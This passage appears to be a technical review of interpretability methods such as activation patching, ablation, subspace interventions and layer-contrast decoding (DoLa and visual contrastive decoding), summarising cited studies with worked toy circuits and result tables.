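In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) corrupted prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is" in three ways, changing the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. All three corruptions led to the same conclusion. Restoring attention had small effects scattered over many layers, and even the heads with larger effects had no attention pattern that would explain how they carry letters to the answer. One head in the last layers of Qwen2.5-3B consistently made the answer worse.

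Datta and colleagues only copied clean activations into corrupted runs, which makes this agreement less reassuring. If several heads must work together to carry the count, restoring them one at a time will give small effects whichever corruption is used. Noising, which copies corrupted activations into clean runs, would test that possibility better. The models were also close to chance on the task, so there may have been little successful counting to locate.

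Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (*Causality ≠ Invariance*, 2026) looked for heads that make a model follow examples such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small". Their corrupted prompts broke the relationship but kept the format, as in "House → Cold, Eagle → Small". They compared the heads with the largest patching effects with the heads that represent a concept most consistently across English, French and multiple-choice prompts. In four models, the top-five lists had no heads in common, and the top-20 lists shared at most four. Copying activations between formats, for example from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, again picked out the heads with the largest patching effects rather than the most consistent ones.

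Patching can select heads whose outputs still carry information about the prompt's format, even when the clean and corrupted prompts share that format. When Opiełka and colleagues added up the selected heads' outputs to make function vectors, the vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Patching had used the difference between two runs to choose the heads, but the vectors contain the heads' entire outputs, including the format information. Subtracting the same heads' outputs on the scrambled prompts might remove some of that information.

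Two different lists of components may reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed in their connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that seemed specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others, and a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Even repeated extractions from the same group gave different circuits.

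Their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests distinguished the two. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running each circuit on the other's inputs before concluding that the mechanisms differ. This check would also be useful for circuits found with different corruptions, because comparing lists of heads cannot show whether one circuit could perform the other's function.

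### When the model repairs the corruption

Patching needs a corruption that changes the output, but sometimes the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that noise only slightly weaker than in the original work on factual recall lets the model recover the right completion. The rescaled score then becomes unstable because its denominator, the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, is close to zero. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and 3.8 in the corrupted one, a patch that raises the corrupted value by 0.1 scores 0.5. To avoid this, Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the two runs differed by more than 0.5.

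Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied the cases that such a filter removes. They corrupted inputs without changing the right answer, for example by misspelling words or replacing them with function words. They tested small attention-only transformers trained on number sequences and five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They restored the clean activations separately at the corrupted and untouched positions to see which positions mattered at each layer.

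In the first layer of the larger number model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring an untouched one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the untouched positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect was at the final token, where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed the same shift, at a depth that varied with the task. This part of the study covered only misspelled and replaced words, because patching requires the two prompts to line up token by token.

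The meaning of a zero patching effect depends on the layer. A word that is the same in both prompts starts with the same embedding, so patching that embedding can't have any effect. A few layers later, attention has brought in information from the corrupted words, so the word's activation differs between the runs and patching it can change the output. Using the same word in both prompts therefore cancels only what the model represents at that position before attention adds context.

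Garg and Beck also tested how well a gradient predicts the effect of corruption. They moved the final token's activation from its clean value towards its corrupted one and compared the change in the answer's logit with the gradient's prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close whether or not the model had recovered. At the full distance, the error in the final layer was six to eight times as large on inputs where the model failed as on those where it recovered. They did not test single heads or neurons, but if the same pattern holds there, attribution patching is least accurate on prompts where the corruption changes the answer, which are the prompts patching studies select.

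## Can patching trigger mechanisms the model would not use on its own?

Restoring one component in a corrupted run leaves all the others corrupted, so the later layers receive a mixture of two runs. Suppose one attention head writes a landmark's city and another writes its country. The clean prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted one is about the Colosseum. If a researcher restores only the city head, the later layers receive "Paris" and "Italy", a combination that neither prompt produces.

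A small circuit shows how this can mislead. Let a be 1 if the city head writes "Paris" and 0 if it writes "Rome". Let b be 1 if the country head writes "Italy" and 0 if it writes "France". A later unit, u, is active only when a and b are both 1:

u = max(0, a + b − 1)

logit difference (Paris minus Rome) = 1 − 2b + 2u

| Run | a | b | u | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
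| Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Corrupted, city head restored | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring the city head fully recovers the clean answer, so its patching score is 1. But on both real prompts the answer depends only on the country head. The city head has an effect in the patched run only because the mixture activates u, which is inactive in the other two runs.

Patching in the other direction doesn't show whether the model would use the mechanism on its own. Corrupting the city head in the clean run sets both a and b to 0, which leaves the logit difference at 1. So patching the head has an effect when denoising but not when noising, as with a backup component in an OR circuit. The two cases have the same outputs in all four states and differ only in whether any real text makes both a and b equal to 1, which patching scores can't show.

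### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines an altered activation as divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce. The paper examines three methods: adding a mean-difference vector, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to copy from one run to another. With all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. This comparison measures how far the activations moved as a group, so it doesn't show what share of interventions left the natural range.

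They also prove that swapping single coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce a divergent one for almost any shape the natural activations fill. For example, if they fill a circle of radius r around zero, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this.

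Divergence can be harmless. If the later layers don't use a direction, moving an activation along it doesn't change what they compute. If they use only the sign of a coordinate, an unusual value with the right sign is harmless too.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under intervention. In their example, a circuit with four inputs and three units outputs class A if any unit is active and class B otherwise. They add the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each of two class B inputs, and both become class A. The input (0, 0, 1, 1) changes class through a unit that natural class A inputs also use, but (0, 0, 1, 0) changes class only through the third unit, which is inactive on every natural input. The predicted class therefore doesn't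 show whether the vector worked through a normal mechanism or a hidden one.

A patch can also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. When Grant and colleagues added a context value to the circuit, the second patched input stayed in class A as long as this value was below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the input switched to a third class, which natural inputs never produce at those values. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would have missed the switch.

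Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output, but it undermines the claim that the model normally produces its answer this way.

One remedy is to penalise altered activations the further they are from natural activations with the intended properties. With a small penalty, distributed alignment search on a Llama-based model kept its accuracy, and the altered activations moved closer to the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways may still be active even when this distance is reduced.

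### Success through a dormant direction

Methods that patch only part of an activation are especially exposed to this problem. If d is a direction of length 1, subspace patching along d gives

patched activation = base + (d · (source − base)) × d

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden units where patching along a mixture of the first two has the same effect as patching the third. The following weights have this property for an input x:

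h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output depends on h₂ and h₃ but not on h₁. Since h₂ is 0 for every input, h₃ alone determines the output. We now patch from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1, along d = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0).

| State | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Source | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patched along d | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch produces the source's output without changing h₃. It reads the difference between the inputs from h₁, which does not affect the output, and writes part of it into h₂, which no natural input activates. A researcher could conclude that h₁ and h₂ carry the variable, although neither contributes to the output on any natural input.

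Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that is disconnected from the output and patch along the rest. In this example that leaves only h₂, and patching it does nothing because it is 0 in both runs. The second is to compare how much natural activations vary along the two parts. Large variation along the disconnected part and almost none along the other is a warning sign.

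In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues contested how common such cases are in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026). The example proves that the illusion is possible, but not that trained language models contain suitable dormant directions or that a search for a useful direction would find them.

### Planting pathways to get ground truth

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason. To get around this, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four existing models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. For each planted unit, they chose a direction in a later layer, measured the highest value along it across all benchmark prompts, and set the unit's threshold slightly above that. The unit is therefore inactive on every benchmark prompt, but an intervention that pushes the activation past the threshold switches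 it on.

They then ran each intervention with the planted units on and off, and labelled it a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer only when the units were on. The tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and choosing "he" or "she".

In three of the four kinds of pathway, the planted units were new or pushed existing neurons outside their normal ranges. In the fourth, 128 existing neurons each stayed within their normal range, and only the combination of their values was unusual.

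Liu and Chen tested whether several detectors could tell wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Some measure how unusual the patched activation is. Grant and colleagues' test isolates the unnatural part of the activation and adds it to natural prompts to see whether the output changes. Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at the later layers:

1. Record the normal range of each later neuron on natural prompts with the same answer.
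2. Repeat the patched run, forcing every neuron to stay within its range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, as a fraction of its typical size on natural prompts.

A variant first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones, which may also remove unusual combinations. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across models, tasks and kinds of pathway.

| Detector | Neurons outside normal ranges | Only the combination unusual |
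|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Variant using similar natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations often did worse than chance at telling genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change was enough when a planted pathway helped, while genuine successes often required a larger one. So an activation that looks normal isn't evidence that the model is using its normal mechanism.

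The first column is the easier test, so its high scores are less impressive. Forcing neurons into their normal ranges is nearly the same as switching off the planted units. On the harder test, in the second column, no detector was reliable across all models and tasks. The scores can also be unstable, since running one GPT-2 setup on different hardware cut the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and changed some detectors' scores by up to 0.21.

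### Do searches find hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen also tested distributed alignment search on the planted models, where a shortcut exists. On the pronoun task, when the planted neurons left their normal ranges, the planted pathways supplied most of the decision margin in 81 to 100 percent of the search's successes. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but between 17 and 76 percent in the larger models. Penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced the share from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent on the pronoun task in GPT-2, the only model where they tried this.

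This supports Makelov and colleagues' concern that a search will use a dormant pathway if one is easy to reach. The results on unmodified models are closer to Wu and colleagues' position. For standard interventions, including ordinary distributed alignment search, at most 0.8 percent of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges.

Liu and Chen also barred the search from using the direction it had found before and the directions along which activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, the search still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks when they excluded only the most variable direction, and none of these successes showed signs of a hidden pathway. The genuine signal probably extends over more directions than they had excluded, an explanation for which they cite Wu and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30 percent of the restricted search's successes on verb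 agreement depended on neurons outside their normal ranges, although this doesn't prove that the model never uses the mechanism.

In the planted models, the same check detected 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved neurons outside their normal ranges, but at most 2.6 percent of those where only the combination of activations was unusual. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that involve neurons outside their normal ranges, but almost no evidence about pathways that involve only unusual combinations.

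A different warning sign is a part of an activation that has more effect than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that on CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score of distributed alignment search is two to three times that of patching the entire activation. A common reading is that the learned direction isolates the concept better. They prove a simpler explanation for small changes. If w is the gradient of the output and Δ is source minus base, then

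effect of patching along d ≈ (w · d) × (d · Δ)

The effects of patching along each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching everything. Patching one direction can change the output more than patching everything only if patching the others together would move the output the opposite way.

In the three-unit network, patching everything raises the output by 4. The best single direction raises it by

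½ × (w · Δ + |w| × |Δ|) = ½ × (4 + √5 × √32) ≈ 8.3

and patching the rest would lower it by about 4.3. The output would be 9.3, although the source itself gives 5. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will favour this direction over one that reproduces the source.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the training objective. With the usual objective, which rewards a higher probability for the source's answer, the learned direction in the final layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output about three times as far as changing the whole input did. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input, the result came close across 14 models. Much of the excess therefore came from the objective and doesn't require a dormant unit. Patching the entire activation at the same place gives a reference that involves no training.

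### Interactions grow with distance

Even without a trained direction, a patching score can include the interaction between a component and the rest of the run. This interaction equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect. For the city head at the start of this section, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 2, so the interaction is −2 and accounts for the entire denoising effect.

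Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive how large this term can be. Let δ_A be the change in the component's output between the two runs, and δ_R the change in everything that bypasses the component on its way to the later layers. If the output changes smoothly, then

interaction = δ_Aᵀ H δ_R

|interaction| ≤ |δ_A| × |δ_R| × maximum curvature

Here H is the Hessian averaged over the states between the four runs. If the curvature stays the same, halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter, while a linear effect only halves. This is a reason to use clean and corrupted prompts that are very similar. When the researchers gradually moved six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted activations, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

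Noising and denoising also rank heads more differently when the prompts differ more. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. On the name-completion task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when the prompt used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

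Head 9.9, which copies the answer to the output, had a denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294. It ranked first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Heads that detect repeated names had almost no effect in denoising but a larger effect in noising, as in an AND circuit.

The interaction can reflect a real dependence between components, so it isn't simply an error to remove. But it does mean that a component may have a different effect in a heavily altered model than in the intact one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a clear case when they corrupted whole groups of heads. Corrupting the heads outside the name-task circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. These outside heads therefore help the intact model, but push it towards the wrong name once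 the circuit is corrupted.

### What should replace a component?

Corrupted prompts are hard to write for some tasks, so researchers often remove a component by replacing its output with a standard value, which they call ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares several ways to choose that value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resample ablation uses its output on another input chosen at random. The paper's own method, optimal ablation, uses one constant for all inputs, trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones.

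Li and Janson separate the damage from ablation into two effects. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component's output carried about the particular input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that no training input produced. For example, resampling may replace a representation of the name "Mary" with one of "Alice". Zero ablation also removes any offset that the component adds on every input, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation can insert an unnatural value too. If a component represents the days of the week as points on a circle, their average is the centre, which corresponds to no day.

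None of these replacements depends on the input, so they all remove all the information the component carried about it. Any damage beyond what the best constant causes must therefore come from spoofing. The table gives the results for attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the name task. The last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from patching in activations from a corrupted prompt.

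| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with corrupted-prompt patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing thus accounts for at least 89 percent of the damage from zero ablation, 67 percent from mean ablation and 82 percent from resampling. These are minimums because even the best constant may cause some spoofing. The damage from patching with a corrupted prompt was close to that from the best constant, which did a median of 88.9 percent as much. This comparison is less exact because a corrupted prompt usually keeps some information about the original input.

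The choice of replacement value also affects how complete a circuit appears. Li and Janson searched for circuits with 1,000 connections on the name task and ablated everything outside them. With optimal ablation, the remaining error was 32 percent lower than with corrupted prompts, 62 percent lower than with means and 88 percent lower than with resampling. Some of the error that seems to come from missing parts of a circuit may therefore come from the replacement values used outside it.

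Because optimal ablation uses a trained constant, it could activate a dormant pathway that helps with the task, as distributed alignment search did in the planted models. The constant carries no information about the particular input, but it could push the model towards answers that are common in the dataset.

Conclusions about large groups of components seem less sensitive to the replacement value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models and measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated each circuit with zeros or means. Their main finding was that circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers recur across examples of a task but aren't specific to it. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit did, but with one of the two extraction methods the gap was only 0.7 percentage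 points with zeros and 1.6 with means. With the other method, it was 5.4 points with zeros and 6.9 with means. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for both methods.

This is compatible with Li and Janson's results. Li and Subramani removed many components at once and compared the effects on accuracy, while Li and Janson measured how much removing each component changed the model's predictions. Changing the replacement value can greatly alter the size of an effect and the ranking of single heads without altering which of two large groups matters more. The robustness check covered only zeros and means, the two constants that require no training, so it doesn't show whether the findings hold with resampled or optimal values.

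## Does subtracting an earlier layer isolate what later layers add?

Patching and ablation compare a run with an altered one, so their results depend on the alteration. Subtracting an earlier layer of the same run avoids this problem because the model and the prompt stay the same. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the difference between the stream at two depths is exactly the sum of what the layers in between added.

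In most current transformers, subtracting an earlier layer's output from a later one's isolates what the layers in between add, because each layer normalises the copy it reads but adds its result to the unnormalised residual stream. In an older design, the model normalises the sum, so the difference also includes the rescaling of everything that earlier layers added.

### What a layer's write leaves open

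The same change by a layer, such as adding 2 to a coordinate that represents a feature, can have different effects depending on the activations already there.

| Before | Write | After | What the layer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 2 | Added the feature |
| 2 | +2 | 4 | Strengthened a feature that was already present |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | Corrected an earlier write |
| −2 | +2 | 0 | Cancelled an earlier write |

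The difference is +2 in every row, so a researcher also needs the value before the layer. A difference across several layers can lose even more information. If layer 10 writes +5 and layer 12 writes −5, the two cancel, although layer 11 may have used the +5 in its own computation.

What a layer adds can be new in one sense but not another. An MLP layer can look up a stored fact or make a feature easier to read, but only attention can add information from the rest of the prompt.

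Nor does the difference show whether later layers use the write. Testing that requires patching or ablating the write.

Finally, part of what the later layers add may be the same for every input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) notes that layers can learn to write vectors whose average is far from zero, and that the network may come to rely on this average. Subtracting an earlier layer therefore doesn't fully cancel the offset shared by all inputs. To remove what the later layers added to that offset, one can average the difference between the layers over many inputs and subtract this average too.

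### Why distant layers are harder to compare

Song and Zhong found that activations in GPT-2 grow more than a hundredfold, so an earlier activation can be much shorter than a later one. If it is a tenth as long, subtracting it changes the later activation's direction by at most 6 degrees, and the result is still mostly the later activation, including its offset. Rescaling both to the same length would give the baseline more weight, but the difference would no longer be what the intervening layers added.

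A feature's direction may also change between layers. Suppose a model represents a feature with strength 3 along (1, 0) at one layer and along (0, 1) at a later one. Subtracting the earlier vector from the later one gives (−3, 3), which looks as if the layers in between removed one feature and added another. Those layers did write that vector, but the model represents the same feature before and after them.

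Belrose and colleagues looked for such drift in Pythia 12B by comparing how the coordinates vary together at each layer. Two coordinates with extreme values appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Without them, the similarity between layers fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart. This doesn't prove that features change direction, because the similarity would also fall if later layers only added new features.

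Their other evidence comes from the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if all the remaining layers wrote nothing. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. At most layers, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small Pythia model and a much larger one. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

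tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The vector b represents the average of what the remaining layers add, and the matrix A converts the layer's representation into the form the last layer uses. A correction trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, but it worked less well between layers whose activations varied in less similar ways. Gradual drift would produce this pattern. But A can also learn to predict some of what later layers compute, so the need for a different A at each layer isn't conclusive evidence of drift either. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several later tools that use the same kind of correction.

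### Subtracting predictions instead of activations

Another approach is to turn both layers into predictions first, since both then assign probabilities to the same tokens. It builds on *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which chooses each token by subtracting the log-probabilities of a weak "amateur" model from those of a strong "expert" model. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, replaced the amateur with an early layer of the same model. They reasoned that later layers add factual knowledge, so the tokens that gain most between the two layers should be more factual. For each token, DoLa works as follows:

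1. Apply the model's output matrix to the final layer and to a set of candidate earlier layers, to get a probability distribution from each.
2. Choose the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final one. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.
3. Discard every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token by its final log-probability minus its early log-probability, and turn the scores back into probabilities.

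Because of the normalisation, this isn't the same as reading the difference between the two activations with the logit lens.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is likely at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes likely only in the later layers. The table uses invented probabilities and adds an implausible third token. It omits the other tokens, which share the remaining probability.

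| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Log of final ÷ early | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.89 |
| purple | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 4.61 | removed |

Without subtraction, the model would output "Seattle". With subtraction alone, it would output "purple", whose probability rose a hundredfold from near zero. The cut-off removes every token with a probability below 0.05, including "purple", so the model outputs "Olympia".

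The cut-off also protects easy tokens that the model has settled on early, but only if their final probability is very high. If the top token has probability p, the others share 1 − p, and each needs at least 0.1p to pass the cut-off, so none can pass once p exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Below that, the subtraction can overturn a right answer, because DoLa gives the highest score to the token whose probability grows by the largest factor between the early and final layers, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.90 at the early layer and 0.85 at the final layer, while a wrong one rises from 0.05 to 0.10. The wrong answer passes the cut-off and gets the higher score because its probability doubled.

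### DoLa's original results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the first LLaMA models. The table gives percentages without and with DoLa. On TruthfulQA, MC1 is how often the best true answer outscores all the false ones, and MC2 is the share of probability the model assigns to true answers. The next column scores free-form answers on truthfulness and informativeness combined. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

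| Model | MC1 | MC2 | Truthful and informative | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

Much of the large gain in MC2 doesn't depend on finding the layer where facts appear. Subtracting only layer 0 raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 to 61.7, achieving 91 percent of the full gain. At layer 0, the residual stream contains only the current token, so this baseline has no information about the rest of the question. Leaving out the conversion back into probabilities in the last step also accounted for about half of the gain. With that conversion, MC2 was 52.2.

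The free-form scores partly reflect fewer refusals. A refusal such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa cut refusals like this from 38.1 to 8.2 percent of answers, while the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4 percent.

The choice of layer mattered on FACTOR, where the model picks the factual continuation of a passage from four options. Choosing layers at random made the three larger models worse than no subtraction. But a single fixed layer, picked on validation data, beat the divergence rule in seven of eight comparisons. On the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, DoLa lowered accuracy from 41.0 to 22.2 percent on news and from 31.6 to 20.9 percent on Wikipedia text, in both cases to below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models have learned too few facts for their layers to differ usefully.

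### DoLa on newer models

In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) reproduced the TruthfulQA gains and extended them to two other model families. MC2 rose from 47.5 to 57.7 percent on Gemma-7B and from 48.0 to 56.3 percent on Mistral-7B. On FACTOR, Mistral gained 4 points on Wikipedia text and nothing on news, while LLaMA-65B lost 1.7 points on Wikipedia text.

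These are all base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit on instruction-tuned models. TriviaQA and StrategyQA are sets of factual questions, and the StrategyQA questions take several steps to answer.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 → 38.7 | 47.1 → 44.3 |
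| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 58.6 → 56.7 | 65.1 → 63.6 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 → 67.3 | 65.6 → 65.5 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 → 73.4 | 73.7 → 71.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 → 78.2 | 51.6 → 50.5 |

They trace the problem to the baseline. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the early layer's distribution in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final layer. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the maximum for this model's vocabulary is about 11.76. Subtracting the logarithm of a uniform distribution shifts every token's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so DoLa's subtraction of a nearly uniform distribution had little effect.

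The rule for choosing the layer makes this worse. It picks the layer whose distribution differs most from the final one, which is usually the least developed. On Llama, it always picked the lowest layer available, either 0 or 16. Sakai and colleagues found that it picked layer 16 in over 80 percent of cases on LLaMA-7B. When they chose the layer with the most concentrated attention, which was usually deeper, MC2 on that model rose from 56.5 to 62.8 percent. The change made almost no difference on Gemma and Mistral.

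DoLa still changed Llama's free-form answers on TruthfulQA. The combined score rose from 37.3 to 52.6 percent, while truthfulness fell from 88.9 to 79.1 percent, much as on LLaMA-33B. A nearly uniform baseline is unlikely to explain this. DoLa also penalises repeated tokens, and the instructions for this test include "I have no comment". If the penalty covers the prompt, it could reduce refusals even without the subtraction.

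Yu and colleagues' own baseline is the same model with a few layers skipped. The remaining layers still run to the end, so the result is in a form the output matrix can decode, but the prediction is worse. On average, the baseline shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model, compared with 0.43 for the early layer. Subtracting this baseline raised GSM8K accuracy on Llama from 77.2 to 81.4 percent, but TriviaQA only from 67.0 to 67.5 percent. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes other variants, including one that extrapolates beyond the last layer.

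A better baseline doesn't help if wrong answers also gain in the late layers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied answers that a model gave a probability of at least 0.95. In Mistral-7B, the logit lead of a wrong answer stayed near zero through most of the network and then rose above 4 in the last layers. The model settled on wrong answers at 89 percent of its depth on average and on right ones at 85 percent, so a late gain didn't indicate that an answer was right.

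Huang and colleagues then tested how many confident errors DoLa removes, using equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers. They subtracted a fixed layer near the end of each model. As a control, they had each model answer again without subtraction. The net gain is the number of errors removed minus the number of right answers lost.

| Model | Errors removed, control | Errors removed, DoLa | Right answers kept, DoLa | Net gain, control | Net gain, DoLa |
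|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 6.2% | 99.5% | +21 | +34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | 80.5% | +3 | −83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 99.0% | +17 | +14 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.5% | 2.2% | 98.3% | −3 | +2 |

DoLa therefore helped a little on Mistral, did about as well as the control on Llama and Tulu, and did serious harm on Qwen. Confident errors are a hard test for DoLa because its usual cut-off prevents it from changing any token with a probability above 0.91.

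### A critique from vision-language models

The most thorough criticism of contrastive decoding concerns models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. One popular remedy, visual contrastive decoding, runs the model again on a noisy copy of the image and subtracts:

new logits = clean logits + α × (clean logits − noisy logits)

The noisy run should rely more on what usually appears in pictures, so subtracting it should remove guesses based on that. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that the improvements have a different cause. They used POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where half the correct answers are "yes".

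Given only the noisy image, LLaVA-v1.5-7B said "yes" less often, so subtracting that run pushed it towards "yes". Yin and colleagues compared this with two sham methods that also favour "yes" but have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives accuracy on COCO photographs, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets. The adversarial questions ask about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

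| Method | Random objects | Adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.1% (39.2%) | 83.6% (42.6%) |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% (46.4%) | 81.9% (53.1%) |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% (40.2%) | 83.7% (44.0%) |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% (44.2%) | 83.6% (50.1%) |

Assuming every changed answer went from "no" to "yes", about 60 percent of the subtraction's changes on random objects were right, compared with 75 percent for the close-call rule. On another set of images, where the model already said "yes" too often, subtraction lowered accuracy from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

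The cut-off explains another part of the gains, because many studies sample the model's answers at random instead of always taking the most likely one. In one example, LLaVA gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent. Sampling would sometimes pick "yes", but the cut-off removes it. Across three models and three kinds of question, the cut-off alone raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and full visual contrastive decoding raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. On average, the cut-off accounts for about 70 percent of the gain in these figures, though Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of it to the cut-off.

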